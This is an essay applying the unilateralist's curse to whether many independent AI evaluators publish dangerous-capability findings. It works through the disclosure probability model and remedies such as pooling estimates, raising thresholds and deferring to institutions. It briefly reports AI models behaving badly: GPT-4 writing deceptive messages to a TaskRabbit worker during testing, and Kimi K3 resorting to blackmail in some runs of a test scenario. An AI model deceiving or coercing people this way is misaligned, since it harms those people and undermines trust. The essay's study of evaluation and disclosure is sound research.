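# The unilateralist's curse and the disclosure of AI capability findings by many independent evaluators

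## Who tests an AI model, and what a capability finding contains

The unilateralist's curse arises when several well-meaning agents can each take an action without the others' consent. The action happens more often than it should, because one agent who overrates it is enough to cause it. The philosophers Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the problem. The problem applies to testing advanced AI models because government institutes, companies, non-profits, universities and lone researchers now test the same models for abilities that could cause serious harm, and many of them can publish what they learn.

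### What a dangerous-capability test is

A dangerous capability is an ability that could help cause serious harm, such as developing software exploits (programs that use a flaw to break into a system) or troubleshooting laboratory work on pathogens. Testers give the model tasks that require the ability and record how far it gets. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023), an early account of such tests, separates what a model can do from what it is inclined to do. It lists nine capabilities worth testing for, including cyber-offence, deception, weapons acquisition and building further AI systems.

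One example is "The Last Ones", a test for which experts built a simulated company network of about 20 machines with a 32-step attack path through it. The tester gives the model a first foothold and an instruction to attack, then counts the steps it completes. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete the whole path. In July 2026, CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, published results from a joint evaluation with its British counterpart. The most capable US models completed 28.5 steps on average, and Kimi K3, a new Chinese model, completed 17. The network has no active defenders, and there is no penalty for setting off an alarm. Completing the path is therefore much stronger evidence that a model can attack small, weakly defended networks than that it can attack well-guarded ones.

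An evaluator is any organization that tests an AI model and could publish the result, including the model's own developer. A capability finding is anything an evaluator learns about what the model can do, from a headline score down to the prompts and outputs behind it.

### How evaluators get access

Developers do much of the testing themselves. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside new models. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal.

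Before release, outsiders can normally test a model only if its developer lets them. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) presents outside tests as additional evidence for claims about what a model can do and how well its safeguards work. Huo (2026) reported in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that Anthropic and OpenAI were both expanding outside testing. An Illinois law described in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) requires large developers to publish their approach to using third parties to assess catastrophic risks.

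Developers set the terms of early access. According to Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, some testers now get days with a model instead of weeks, and they often share a single connection with a cap on its use. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, also describe shortages of access, information and time. According to *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), companies also largely control who tests, what the tests cover and what reaches the public. Lawrence Chan, a former researcher at the evaluator METR, told Axios that because access is voluntary, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that publishes against a developer's wishes may not be given access to the developer's next model.

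An experiment at Carnegie Mellon University shows what early access can add. In *ExploitBench*, Lee and Brumley (2026) gave models 41 known flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser, and measured how far each model got towards a working attack. The highest level was arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code on the target. Of eight publicly available models, one reached that level, on one flaw. Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which the two researchers could use only under a collaboration agreement, reached it on 18. An evaluator with only public access in May 2026 would have greatly underestimated what the most capable models could do.

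An evaluator's lead in knowledge may not last. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) says that, until recently, outsiders often tested the final version of a model shortly before its public release. Soon after such a test, anyone could buy ordinary access to the model and look for the same capabilities.

A company that sells ordinary access to its models can still cut off an evaluator whose tests trigger its misuse controls. *Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) put questions about hazardous biology to several companies' models, and OpenAI revoked the auditor's key for "prohibitive biological use". The revocation came after the tests, so it did not affect the results.

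No developer has that power over downloaded copies of an open-weight model, whose trained parameters (weights) are public. Third parties can run such a model on their own infrastructure, as TechInformed explained, so anyone with enough computing power can test it without permission. Others can rent the computing power. Agarwal, for example, accessed the same model through both its developer's service and an unrelated company that hosted the published weights.

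### The kinds of evaluator

Canada's industry department, ISED, wrote *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide to reporting, as part of a series by members of an international network of government testing bodies. In it, ISED distinguishes developers, third-party evaluators, government agencies and independent researchers, and observes that their different positions and interests lead to different norms of disclosure.

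The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tests models on narrow cyber skills at four levels of difficulty and on whole attacks against simulated networks. In their joint evaluation in July, the British and American institutes tested closed US models with system-level safeguards switched off to measure the most the models could do. Ordinary customers cannot switch off these safeguards, so they cannot fully check the result.

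METR is a research non-profit that assesses whether advanced AI systems could pose catastrophic risks to society, according to EA Forum's *METR*. It began as a team inside the Alignment Research Center and, under its earlier name, ARC Evals, tested GPT-4 and Claude before their wider release.

Gray Swan is a company that tests AI models. By early December 2026, its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* held 78 reports on individual models and results from 17 benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks. The company publishes every result but keeps the test items private so that they don't end up in the training data for new models. It also pays members of the public to attack models in open competitions.

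Lee and Brumley, the academic example, were much more open, posting all their code, the packaged test environments and the full transcripts from the public models. Agarwal, the only named author of an audit published under the name Anzen Research, had a similar policy. Agarwal describes all the audit's logs as public, but the question-by-question logs for Kimi K3 on two knowledge tests are missing from the public repository.

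The sources don't give a total number of evaluators. Bak-Coleman's critical essay *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (2026) counts twelve member organisations in one association, the AI Evaluator Forum. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* found 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations between March 2023 and August 2026, but one evaluator can write many reports. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* found few outside evaluators in developers' own documents, and the same names recurred across developers. System cards would not normally list someone who downloads a model and tests it unasked, so a count based on them misses the evaluators whom developers control least.

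### The layers of a finding

An information hazard is a risk of harm from spreading true information. In 2023, when outside evaluation was still undeveloped, Shevlane and colleagues warned that testing could itself create hazards. Test materials could spread dangerous capabilities or speed up their development. Competing developers who saw each other's results might behave less responsibly. If tests were widely available, developers could train models to pass them without making the models safe. A test can also do harm while it runs, even if nobody publishes it. During an evaluation of GPT-4, testers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs.

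These warnings concern different pieces of information, and an evaluator can release some and hold back others. The pieces differ in how useful they are to a misuser, a rival developer and a defender, meaning anyone who works to prevent the harm.

The fact that somebody ran a test is the least revealing part of a capability finding. It gives almost nothing to someone who wants to misuse the model, but a rival may infer that a new model is close to release. A defender learns that someone has looked at the danger and whom to ask about it.

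A headline score can matter even without further detail. Shevlane and colleagues cited a saying that the most valuable secret about the nuclear bomb in the 1940s was that it was possible, and argued that demonstrating a new means of attack could draw money into weapons programmes. Scores on dangerous tasks also tend to rise with a model's general ability, so a rival can learn something from them about the whole product. Defenders can use a score to judge how urgently to act if they know its margin of error. ISED gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval, the range in which the score would be expected to fall on similar questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so another model's score of 87 may reflect no real difference.

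Comparing models' scores helps people choose among them. Gray Swan reports the chance that a single attempt to get help with chemical weapons will break through a model's safeguards. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon. Those figures can help a business pick the safer product or a misuser pick the easier target. They may also shame developers into improving their safeguards. Shevlane and colleagues feared that if capabilities were compared, a developer that saw itself falling behind would sacrifice safety to catch up. Comparisons over time can help defenders anticipate when an ability now confined to a few closed models will reach models that anyone can download.

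The task set is the collection of problems and, often, their answers. In chemistry, biology or computer security, it may amount to instructions for doing harm, and misusers could also train a model on it. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp builds evaluations, told Axios that a client wanted a harder cyber test made of serious, unpublished software flaws. He would have to buy them at $50,000 to $100,000 each, in a market where governments also bid. A leak of that test would give attackers flaws they could exploit. Rival developers can also train on a published task set, by accident or on purpose, which can raise their scores without making their models safer. But other evaluators need the tasks to repeat a test and find its mistakes. Two months after Lee and Brumley released their task set, the British and American institutes used it to measure Kimi K3.

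Elicitation methods are the prompts, tools or extra training that bring out the most a model can do. Shevlane and colleagues advised particular caution where a method had taken creativity, expert knowledge or long experiment to produce, because it might work on similar models. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) also treated methods for eliciting more dangerous capabilities as potentially sensitive to share. Full details of how testers got past a model's safeguards would be what ISED calls a "step-by-step adversarial playbook". The same details may help a rival developer improve its own product, since a new method can make an existing model perform much better. Researchers showed this when GPT-3 was many months old, by prompting it to reason in steps. If the method includes extra training, the test may also leave behind a more dangerous model. Shevlane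 and colleagues compared the most inventive work of this kind to gain-of-function research in virology, which gives viruses new abilities.

Defenders still need to know how hard the evaluator tried. In Agarwal's audit, Kimi K3 used blackmail in 4% of runs of a fictional scenario on its developer's service, with step-by-step reasoning on and a content filter active. On another company's service, with both off, the rate was 22% to 26%, depending on who or what judged the answers. The scenario tests inclination more than ability, but capability scores have the same problem. Without the settings, readers can't tell whether a low score means that the model is harmless or that the evaluator didn't try hard enough.

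The last layer is the harmful output itself, such as a working exploit or a corrected laboratory protocol. A misuser who has it no longer needs the model. Rivals gain little beyond a training example. Its value to a defender depends on whether there is something to repair. A software company can use an exploit to find and fix the flaw, and the flaws in Lee and Brumley's test already had patches. A protocol for work on a pathogen offers no such quick fix. Accordingly, the release policy of *BioDisclose* (2026), a benchmark of how readily models disclose hazardous biomedical information, makes overall results and selected model responses public but replaces procedural details with placeholders.

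Several evaluators can hold the same finding, and each can publish any part of it without asking the others. Once one does, the others can no longer keep that part secret. The decision therefore falls to whichever evaluator worries least about publication, even if all of them mean well and most think publishing is a mistake.

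## Why the least cautious evaluator decides: the argument and its arithmetic

*The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) introduces the problem with an imaginary case. Scientists working on an HIV vaccine accidentally create a strain that spreads through the air. The details could help someone build a biological weapon, but they could also help others develop defences. Most of the group think publication is too risky. One member disagrees and mentions the discovery at a conference, and soon the details are widely known.

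Everyone in the group means well, and the scientist who spoke may be no worse at judging risks than the others. The problem is the number of people who could have spoken. Bostrom and colleagues give a simple model for calculating the probability that at least one member of the group will underestimate the danger.

### The model

Each of N evaluators has the same capability finding and can publish it. The true value of publication, V*, is all the good it would do for everyone minus all the harm. Someone should publish if V* is above zero, and nobody should if it is below zero.

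No evaluator knows V*, so each one makes an estimate, which equals V* plus an error, d. A positive error makes publication look better than it is. The errors are random and independent, so one evaluator's error doesn't help predict another's. An evaluator publishes only if its estimate is above zero.

Suppose publication would do more harm than good, so V* is negative. An evaluator then publishes only if its error is larger than the net harm, −V*. If V* is −1, for example, an evaluator with an error of 0.8 arrives at an estimate of −0.2 and stays silent, while one with an error of 1.3 arrives at an estimate of 0.3 and publishes.

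The function F describes how large the errors tend to be. For any number x, F(x) is the probability that an error is no greater than x. F(−V*) is therefore the probability that a single evaluator correctly stays silent. The probability that it wrongly publishes is

p = 1 − F(−V*)

The finding stays private only if all N evaluators stay silent. Because the errors are independent, the probability of that is F(−V*) multiplied by itself N times, or F(−V*)^N. In every other case at least one evaluator publishes, so the probability of a harmful publication is

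P = 1 − F(−V*)^N

As N grows, F(−V*)^N shrinks towards 0 and P rises towards 1. *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, proves this and gives one exception. If errors cannot exceed some limit and the harm is greater than that limit, no evaluator errs by enough to disclose the finding, however many hold it.

### How the odds change with the harm and the number of evaluators

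To calculate figures from the formula, Bostrom and colleagues assume that the errors follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of them lie between −1 and 1.

For a mildly harmful finding, with V* = −1, F(1) is 0.841, so an evaluator working alone stays silent 84% of the time and publishes 16% of the time. With five equally careful evaluators, the probability that all stay silent is 0.841^5, or 0.42, so at least one publishes 58% of the time. That figure rises to 82% with ten such evaluators and to over 99% with thirty.

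The chance of publication falls quickly as the harm grows:

| Evaluators holding the finding | V* = −1 | V* = −2 | V* = −3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16% | 2% | 0.1% |
| 5 | 58% | 11% | 0.7% |
| 10 | 82% | 21% | 1% |
| 30 | over 99% | 50% | 4% |

The chance of publication reaches one half with about four evaluators if V* is −1, about 30 if it is −2, and more than 500 if it is −3. If all twelve members of the AI Evaluator Forum held a finding with V* = −1, the chance that at least one would publish it would be 87%.

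More harmful findings are less likely to be published but do more damage if they are. The expected loss is the harm multiplied by the probability of publication. For thirty evaluators, it is about 1 at both V* = −1 and V* = −2, because the harm doubles while the probability halves. It peaks at about 1.3 when V* is near −1.5. At V* = −3 it falls to 0.12, because all thirty evaluators almost always recognise the danger.

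These values measure harm relative to the size of the evaluators' errors. A V* of −1 is a harm about as large as a typical error in judging it, which can still be large in absolute terms. If the harm and the spread of the errors both triple, the chance that at least one of thirty evaluators will publish is still over 99%, and the damage is three times as large. The curse is therefore strongest where the harm is modest or hard to judge.

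Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, expects people to reach very different conclusions about small chances of extreme disaster. Such events are so rare that there is little data about them, so people have to rely on differing models of what might happen.

*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) explains why the harm of publishing a biological finding is hard to estimate. The harm depends partly on who might misuse the information. A rogue state might be able to exploit a fact that would be useless to a lone terrorist. If a fact is easy to discover, sophisticated misusers may already know it, but a larger number of unskilled ones would never have found it themselves. A finding may also be only one part of what a misuser needs, in which case the danger depends on how many other parts are still missing.

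An evaluator that has found a new way to get dangerous help from an AI model faces the same questions. Lewis and colleagues argue that uncertainty about a hazard is usually a reason for caution, because underestimating it has worse consequences than overestimating it. The evaluators in the unilateralist's curse model don't add this caution and publish as soon as they estimate that the value of publishing is above zero.

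### The winner's curse

Bostrom and colleagues compare the problem to the winner's curse, the tendency of the winner of an auction to pay too much. *The Winner's Curse* (Thaler, 1988) traces the idea to a 1971 article by three engineers at the oil company Atlantic Richfield. Suppose several companies bid for the right to drill on the same piece of land. The oil is worth the same to all of them, but each relies on its own experts' estimate of how much there is. Even if the estimates are right on average, some will be far too high, and a company with one of those tends to win. It then finds less oil than it expected and may lose money.

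Thaler and Imas (2025) point out in *Economics anomalies are interesting to read about, but do they matter?* that a company's winning bids aren't typical of all its bids, because they are mostly for the sites about which its geologists were unusually optimistic. Similarly, the evaluator that publishes a harmful finding isn't a typical evaluator. With errors like those above, the highest of five estimates is on average about 1.2 above the true value, and the highest of thirty is about 2.0 above it. This is why at least one of thirty evaluators will almost always publish a finding with V* = −1, and will publish one with V* = −2 about half the time.

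More bidders make the winner's curse worse too. In auction experiments Thaler describes, groups of three to five usually made a profit, but groups of six or seven lost an average of 88 cents per round, when bidders who allowed properly for the competition should have made $4.68. People bid more aggressively in the larger groups, when they should have bid more cautiously. The Atlantic Richfield engineers said a company should feel "ill" after winning a tract against 50 others.

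A bidder facing the winner's curse wants a purchase that is good for itself and bears the loss if it overpays, whereas the evaluators in the model want to do what is best for everyone, and everyone bears the harm from a mistake. An evaluator that publishes too readily may therefore never suffer the kind of loss that might teach an oil company to lower its bids.

### The contrast with Condorcet's jury theorem

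Adding competent evaluators makes the outcome worse, which may seem odd. The best-known reason to expect the opposite is a theorem published by the French philosopher Condorcet in 1785. It concerns a group that chooses by majority vote between two options, one of which is correct. Each member has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021), the probability that the majority is right then increases with the size of the group, counting only odd sizes to avoid ties, and approaches 1. Similarly, the more often a coin biased towards heads is tossed, the more likely it is that most tosses land heads.

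The five evaluators considering a finding with V* = −1 meet Condorcet's conditions, since each is right 84% of the time and their errors are independent. If they decided by majority vote, they would wrongly publish about 3% of the time, compared with 58% when each can publish alone. They have the same information in both cases, but only a vote lets four cautious evaluators overrule one who underrates the danger.

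Bostrom and colleagues describe the curse as, in a sense, the "obverse" of the jury theorem. As a group grows, its average estimate tends to get closer to the truth, but its highest estimate tends to rise further above it. Whether a larger group does better depends on which estimate decides the outcome.

### Why good faith and sound judgement don't prevent it

The curse can lead to a harmful publication even when every agent cares only about the common good, as the model assumes. Self-interest can cause further mistakes, because what benefits one agent may harm everyone else.

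Bostrom and colleagues give a real case of people publishing a dangerous secret on principle after everyone else who knew it had chosen not to. Until the late 1970s, probably only four governments knew how a hydrogen bomb worked, and each had kept it secret. Staff at *The Progressive*, an American magazine, then pieced the mechanism together and published it. They believed that secrecy let a small security elite decide nuclear policy without proper public scrutiny, and that ending it was worth the risk of helping countries such as India, Pakistan and South Africa to build the bomb. Bostrom and colleagues think it may be too soon to say whether the staff were wrong.

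The curse arises even when each evaluator's judgement about publication is right on average, as it is in the model, where errors in either direction are equally likely. Excessive optimism is a separate problem that makes matters worse, because even a single evaluator may then publish something very harmful.

Even a group that is too pessimistic on average can produce an over-optimistic result. Thaler describes 48 auctions that Max Bazerman and William Samuelson held in MBA classes at Boston University. They sold jars of coins and other objects, each jar worth $8. The students' average estimate was $5.13, but the average winning bid was $10.01.

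A large group of evaluators can publish a harmful finding even when its members tend to exaggerate the harm. Suppose that thirty evaluators each exaggerate it by an average of one standard deviation. At least one would still publish a finding with V* = −1 about half the time, because the exaggeration has the same effect as raising the true harm from 1 to 2. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that having many agents can also be useful when everyone is too cautious, though they suspect that such cases are rare. For example, if evaluators underrate a beneficial finding so much that each would publish it only 16% of the time, at least one of five will publish it 58% of the time.

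### Why it matters that nobody can take information back

The curse also applies to actions that people can reverse, but in a milder form. Bostrom and colleagues note that undoing a mistake takes resources, that the mistake can do damage before anyone notices it, and that agents who disagree may end up in a long struggle. Some mistakes are much harder to undo. In 1859 Thomas Austin, an Australian grazier, imported a dozen or two European rabbits, expecting them to do little harm. Many others could have done the same but hadn't. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

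Published information is at least as hard to remove, because every reader can keep a copy and pass it on. Esvelt (2018), in *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards*, warns that "it takes just one well-meaning scientist to irretrievably release" a technological hazard of this kind. He wrote this after a team built the horsepox virus, a relative of smallpox, from commercially made pieces of DNA and published its method. Specialists already knew this was possible, but news reports then explained the principle, and what it might make possible, to the public.

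Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asks whether the synthesis was a case of the unilateralist's curse and imagines one scientist out of 100 pursuing research that all of them should have left alone. Even if each scientist independently had only a 1% chance of making that mistake, the formula gives a 63% chance that at least one of them would.

Time also matters, because an evaluator that stays silent can still publish later but can't undo publication. The physicist Joseph Rotblat realised in 1939 that splitting uranium could lead to an explosion of unprecedented power. He at first vowed to tell nobody, but when war broke out he decided that Germany was probably working on a bomb and confided in colleagues. According to Bostrom and his coauthors, this triggered Britain's atomic bomb project.

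The model has each evaluator decide once, but it is easy to extend to repeated decisions. If five evaluators each decided six times whether to publish a finding, with new and independent errors each time, the chance of publication would be the same as if thirty evaluators each decided once. In practice an evaluator would probably repeat many of its earlier errors, so the chance would grow more slowly. But it could never fall, because a published finding cannot be made secret again.

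### When any one body can block publication

The problem also works in reverse. Suppose that five bodies have tested a model together and agreed that none will publish without the consent of all the others, so the body with the least favourable estimate decides. Suppose also that publication would be good, with V* = +1. Each body will wrongly oppose it if its error is below −1, which happens 16% of the time. All five consent only 42% of the time (0.841^5 again), so at least one blocks a beneficial publication 58% of the time. With thirty bodies, the figure would be over 99%. Bostrom and colleagues treat this veto problem as the same curse with the sign reversed.

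"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" uses a Norse myth to illustrate how one party can block something all the others support. Hel, the goddess of the underworld, promised to release the god Baldr if everything in the world shed a tear for him. Everything did except one giantess, so Baldr had to stay. The paper also cites the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. In 2011 the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that it would hinder peace talks. National interests clearly explain some vetoes, so the Council is an imperfect example of well-meaning agents who disagree about the common good.

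Blocking a finding can do harm by leaving defenders ignorant. Lewis and colleagues describe researchers who reported in 2013 that they had found a new botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins couldn't neutralise. They withheld the genetic sequence to keep it from misusers, but this also severely limited how many groups could work on a treatment. Other laboratories later tested strains of the organism, and their results contradicted the claim about the antitoxins. The researchers withheld the sequence by choice, but a veto by someone else could have done the same harm.

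When any one of five evaluators can publish, a finding with V* = +1 stays private only if all five misjudge it, which happens about once in 10,000 cases. A finding with V* = −1 is published equally rarely when any one of the five can block publication. Moving from free publication to unanimous consent would therefore prevent almost all harmful publications of this size, but also more than half of the equally beneficial ones.

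### The model's assumptions

The figures above depend on the following assumptions:

- All the evaluators hold the same finding. They either publish it or don't, and it makes no difference who publishes it or how many of them do.
- Any evaluator can publish without the others' consent, and nothing later prevents the harm. Armstrong gives a contrasting example: a researcher who puts forward a promising malaria drug despite signs of possible side effects can rely on many later stages of testing to catch them.
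- Publication has a single true value for the common good, which one can express as a number, and every evaluator is trying to serve that good.
- Each estimate equals the true value plus a random error. The errors are independent and come from the same distribution, which in the worked examples is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, except where stated.
- The number of evaluators is fixed, and adding another doesn't make the rest more or less accurate.
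- Each evaluator decides once, without consulting the others or knowing what they have decided.
- Each evaluator acts on its own estimate alone and doesn't consider what the others' silence might tell it. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* accepts the formula but emphasises this condition, since agents who reasoned strategically would behave differently.

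## The case for deferring to other evaluators

Bostrom and colleagues propose a "principle of conformity" to counter the curse. It applies to an agent who wants to serve the common good and knows that others could take or block the same action. That agent should act alone, or block alone, less often, by just enough that if everyone did the same, the group would on average act neither too often nor too rarely. An evaluator following the principle will sometimes withhold a finding that it believes the public should have.

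The case for accepting this starts from the fact that all the evaluators care only about the common good. Suppose the true values of findings follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that harmful findings are as common as beneficial ones, and evaluators' errors are as before. An evaluator that always knew the true value would publish every beneficial finding and no harmful one. A single fallible evaluator that publishes whenever its estimate is above zero achieves 71% of that net benefit. Five such evaluators, each free to publish, achieve 53%, and thirty achieve 17%. The four extra evaluators are as competent and well-meaning as the first, yet the world would be better off if they had never tested the model. Each of the five therefore has reason to choose in advance a rule that restrains all of them, itself included.

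An evaluator can follow the principle without believing that its own judgement is worse than the others'. The principle also does not depend on a particular moral theory. Someone who thinks that right actions are those allowed by the best set of rules could treat it as one of those rules, while others could treat it as a practical aid to doing good. In an earlier version of their paper, Bostrom and colleagues compare it to the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's account of authority, in which people should normally accept an authority if obeying it makes them more likely to do what they already have reason to do.

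An evaluator can comply by sharing evidence and reasoning with the others, by privately setting a higher bar for its own estimate before it acts, or by keeping its opinion but letting something else decide.

Five evaluators, A to E, have separately found a series of prompts that gets an open-weight model to correct mistakes in a dangerous laboratory procedure. The true value of publishing the prompts is −1. A estimates it at +0.3, B at −0.4, C at −0.8, D at −1.4 and E at −2.2. A expects the developer to fix the weakness once it is public, but overlooks that nobody can fix the copies people have already downloaded. If each evaluator acts on its own estimate, A will publish the prompts.

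### Pooling evidence and reasons

Bostrom and colleagues call the sharing of data and reasoning a first line of defence. In their model, the best joint estimate is the average of the individual ones. Here the average is −0.9, so the group keeps the prompts private. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, so the average of five estimates is typically off by less than half as much as a single estimate. Five evaluators who averaged their estimates would wrongly publish a finding with V* = −1 about 1% of the time.

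Discussion can also correct the estimates themselves. If B mentions the downloaded copies, A may change its mind. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay that applies the curse to campaigning for the welfare of AI systems, gives an invented example. Ten organisations that each misjudge a harmful plan 10% of the time have only a 35% chance of all getting it right. If criticism from inside and outside each organisation cuts its error rate to 3%, the chance rises to 74%.

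A has to tell the others something to learn what they think, and telling people may be the act in dispute. A doesn't know who else has found the prompts. Suppose it consults five evaluators who haven't, and each of them feels free to publish on its own judgement. Ten evaluators now hold the finding instead of five, and the chance that someone publishes it rises from 58% to 82%.

Consultation also creates more places from which a finding can leak. Thurnherr (2025), in *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share*, considered what the British and American institutes should tell an international network of similar bodies. Like elicitation methods, leaked results could help misusers, because they could reveal promising lines of research that the misusers had overlooked. Thurnherr would share evaluation standards by default but decide case by case about detailed methods.

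A could therefore begin with a general question that contains no prompts, such as whether the others would publish a method of this kind for a model that nobody can withdraw. Shevlane and colleagues mention another way to reveal little, which is to report when a model has passed a set threshold of danger. A could also ask the others to agree, before they hear any details, to abide by the group's decision, because consulting them without such an agreement may make matters worse.

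The best time for evaluators to consult each other about disclosure is before any of them has a result. Lewis and colleagues, writing about biotechnology, warn that a public dispute over whether to release something also publicises it and shows misusers which approaches experts fear most. They recommend predicting which work is likely to produce hazardous information and deciding in advance how to handle it. Esvelt adds that scientific incentives discourage researchers from seeking early advice. Evaluators who want credit for a discovery may be just as reluctant to describe their plans to competitors.

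Evaluators may not reach agreement by talking either, because they start from different assumptions about misusers, developers and defenders. The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that perfectly rational people who start from the same assumptions must reach the same conclusion if each knows the others' conclusions, knows that the others know theirs, and so on. Bostrom and colleagues note that disagreements often remain after a thorough briefing and a joint discussion.

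However, Thurnherr warns that institutes that share everything may end up with a research "monoculture". If all five evaluators had learned from the same source that developers can patch any model, they would all make A's mistake, and averaging their estimates would not remove it.

### Raising the bar in private

If A decides that it can't safely consult anyone, it can still use a remedy from auctions. A sensible bidder allows for the winner's curse by asking what the item is likely to be worth if their bid wins, and so offers less than their first estimate.

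A can reason in a similar way. If another evaluator publishes the prompts, A's silence changes nothing. Its decision matters only if all the others stay silent, which would make A the most optimistic of the five. A should therefore estimate the value of publishing on the assumption that the other four have stayed silent.

Before A considers the other evaluators, it should shrink its estimate of +0.3 to an expected value of +0.15, because findings are worth 0 on average and a positive estimate is likely to be partly luck. Suppose each of the other four would publish if its estimate were above zero, and none has. The expected value of publication then falls to about −0.7. A can reach this conclusion without telling anyone about the prompts.

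But, as *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* explains, the others can reason in the same way. If they would stay silent whatever they thought of the finding, A could learn nothing from their silence and would again have reason to trust its own estimate and publish. The others could work that out too, and the reasoning would start over.

The way out is a shared bar, T. Each evaluator publishes only if its estimate is above T, and T is the number that gives the best average result when everyone uses it. To find it, Bostrom and colleagues maximise the expected value of the group's decisions, which one can write as

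∫ V × P(V) × [1 − F(T − V)^N] dV

Here P(V) describes how often a finding has a true value of V. The term in square brackets is the probability that at least one of the N evaluators has an estimate above T and publishes. The integral adds up the value of everything the group would publish, counting harm as negative.

The best bar is 0 for a single evaluator, 0.54 for two and 1 for four, and the same calculation gives about 1.13 for five. An evaluator whose estimate falls exactly on the bar should be indifferent about publishing, because publication has an expected value of zero once the evaluator takes into account that all the others are below the bar.

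A's estimate of +0.3 is too low to justify publishing even if only one other evaluator has found the prompts, so A only needs to know that at least one has. The exact number matters more for an evaluator with an estimate of, say, +0.8, because it should publish if one other evaluator has found them but not if three others have.

If all five evaluators use a bar of 1.13, the chance that someone publishes a finding with V* = −1 drops from 58% to 8%. But a finding with V* = +1 then stays private about 5% of the time, up from 0.01% when everyone acts freely.

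These figures rest on the strong assumptions that the true values of findings follow the bell curve described above and that the evaluators' errors are independent and equally large. They also assume that every evaluator knows all this, how many others there are, and that they all use the same bar. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge that real agents will probably start from different assumptions, share some information and know only roughly how many of them there are, which makes the calculation far more complex. The evaluators also need to cooperate, because if just one of the five raises its bar to 1.13 and the rest leave theirs unchanged, the chance of a harmful publication falls only from 58% to 51%.

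A private bar also works poorly when judgements are crude. Suppose an evaluator can tell only whether publication seems good or bad, and is right 75% of the time. With fifteen such evaluators, at least one will think a harmful finding should be published almost 99% of the time. The evaluators can't raise the bar, because every favourable impression is equally strong. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the evaluators would do better to act on a favourable impression only some of the time, chosen at random. For fifteen evaluators, the formula in *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed* gives an optimal frequency of about 15%, assuming that good and bad findings are equally common and that both kinds of mistake are equally bad. Even then, they would publish 43% of harmful findings and miss 18% of beneficial ones. By majority vote, they would be wrong less than 2% of the time.

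Evaluators may disagree more about when to publish than about whether to. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse* points out that the sooner someone acts compared with everyone else, the more likely they are to have acted too soon. A could therefore wait longer than seems necessary and use the time to look for a safe way to consult the others.

### Letting something else decide

Under the remaining approach, A may still believe that publication would be good, but it doesn't act on that belief alone. Bostrom and colleagues summarize this as "comply in action, defy in thought". They call it moral deference because A defers about what to do, not what to believe.

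Almost any rule that gives the decision to one member removes the group's bias. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the tallest agent decides and everyone else abides by the result. Height has nothing to do with judgement, but the rule works because only one agent's misjudgement can lead to publication. Five evaluators following this rule would publish a finding with V* = −1 about 16% of the time. Bostrom and colleagues don't recommend the rule, because it doesn't protect against the tallest agent's own errors and few people would accept it.

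Existing laws and customs are a more natural choice. In the early 2000s, some people thought two studies could help bioweapons developers. A group of scientific journals then agreed to screen papers for information that was especially easy to misuse, and to seek outside advice about whether to publish those papers. No law required this, but it made it less likely that a single enthusiastic author or editor would decide whether a paper was published.

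For many AI evaluators, the closest equivalent is a contract. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* describes several possible terms for evaluators who work inside a developer. They might disclose only that a review took place, with its purpose and dates, or publish a summary of their findings without the detailed evidence. The agreement could also let the developer block the findings. Such terms would restrain an evaluator, but they would give the decision to a company with an interest in the outcome. They also wouldn't restrain A, which downloaded the model without signing an agreement.

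A could instead ask a public authority, but it may not know of one that would answer. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found no clear place in the US government for independent finders or companies to report AI capabilities voluntarily. It also found no clear way to settle disputes between a company and its contracted evaluators over how serious a finding is. Without a trusted channel, finders may publish too early, which can alert people who would misuse the capability. An evaluator willing to defer may therefore act alone because it has no other option.

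Bostrom and colleagues see two further limits. An institution may be biased. And if evaluators obey only their own country's laws, the same problem arises among countries, because the country with the most favorable view of publication is the most likely to allow it.

Where no suitable institution exists, a group can create a procedure. In mid-1974 a large group of American microbiologists agreed to pause research that combined DNA from different sources until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until a conference at Asilomar in February 1975, where participants agreed on guidelines for resuming the work.

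### Holding a vote, or imagining one

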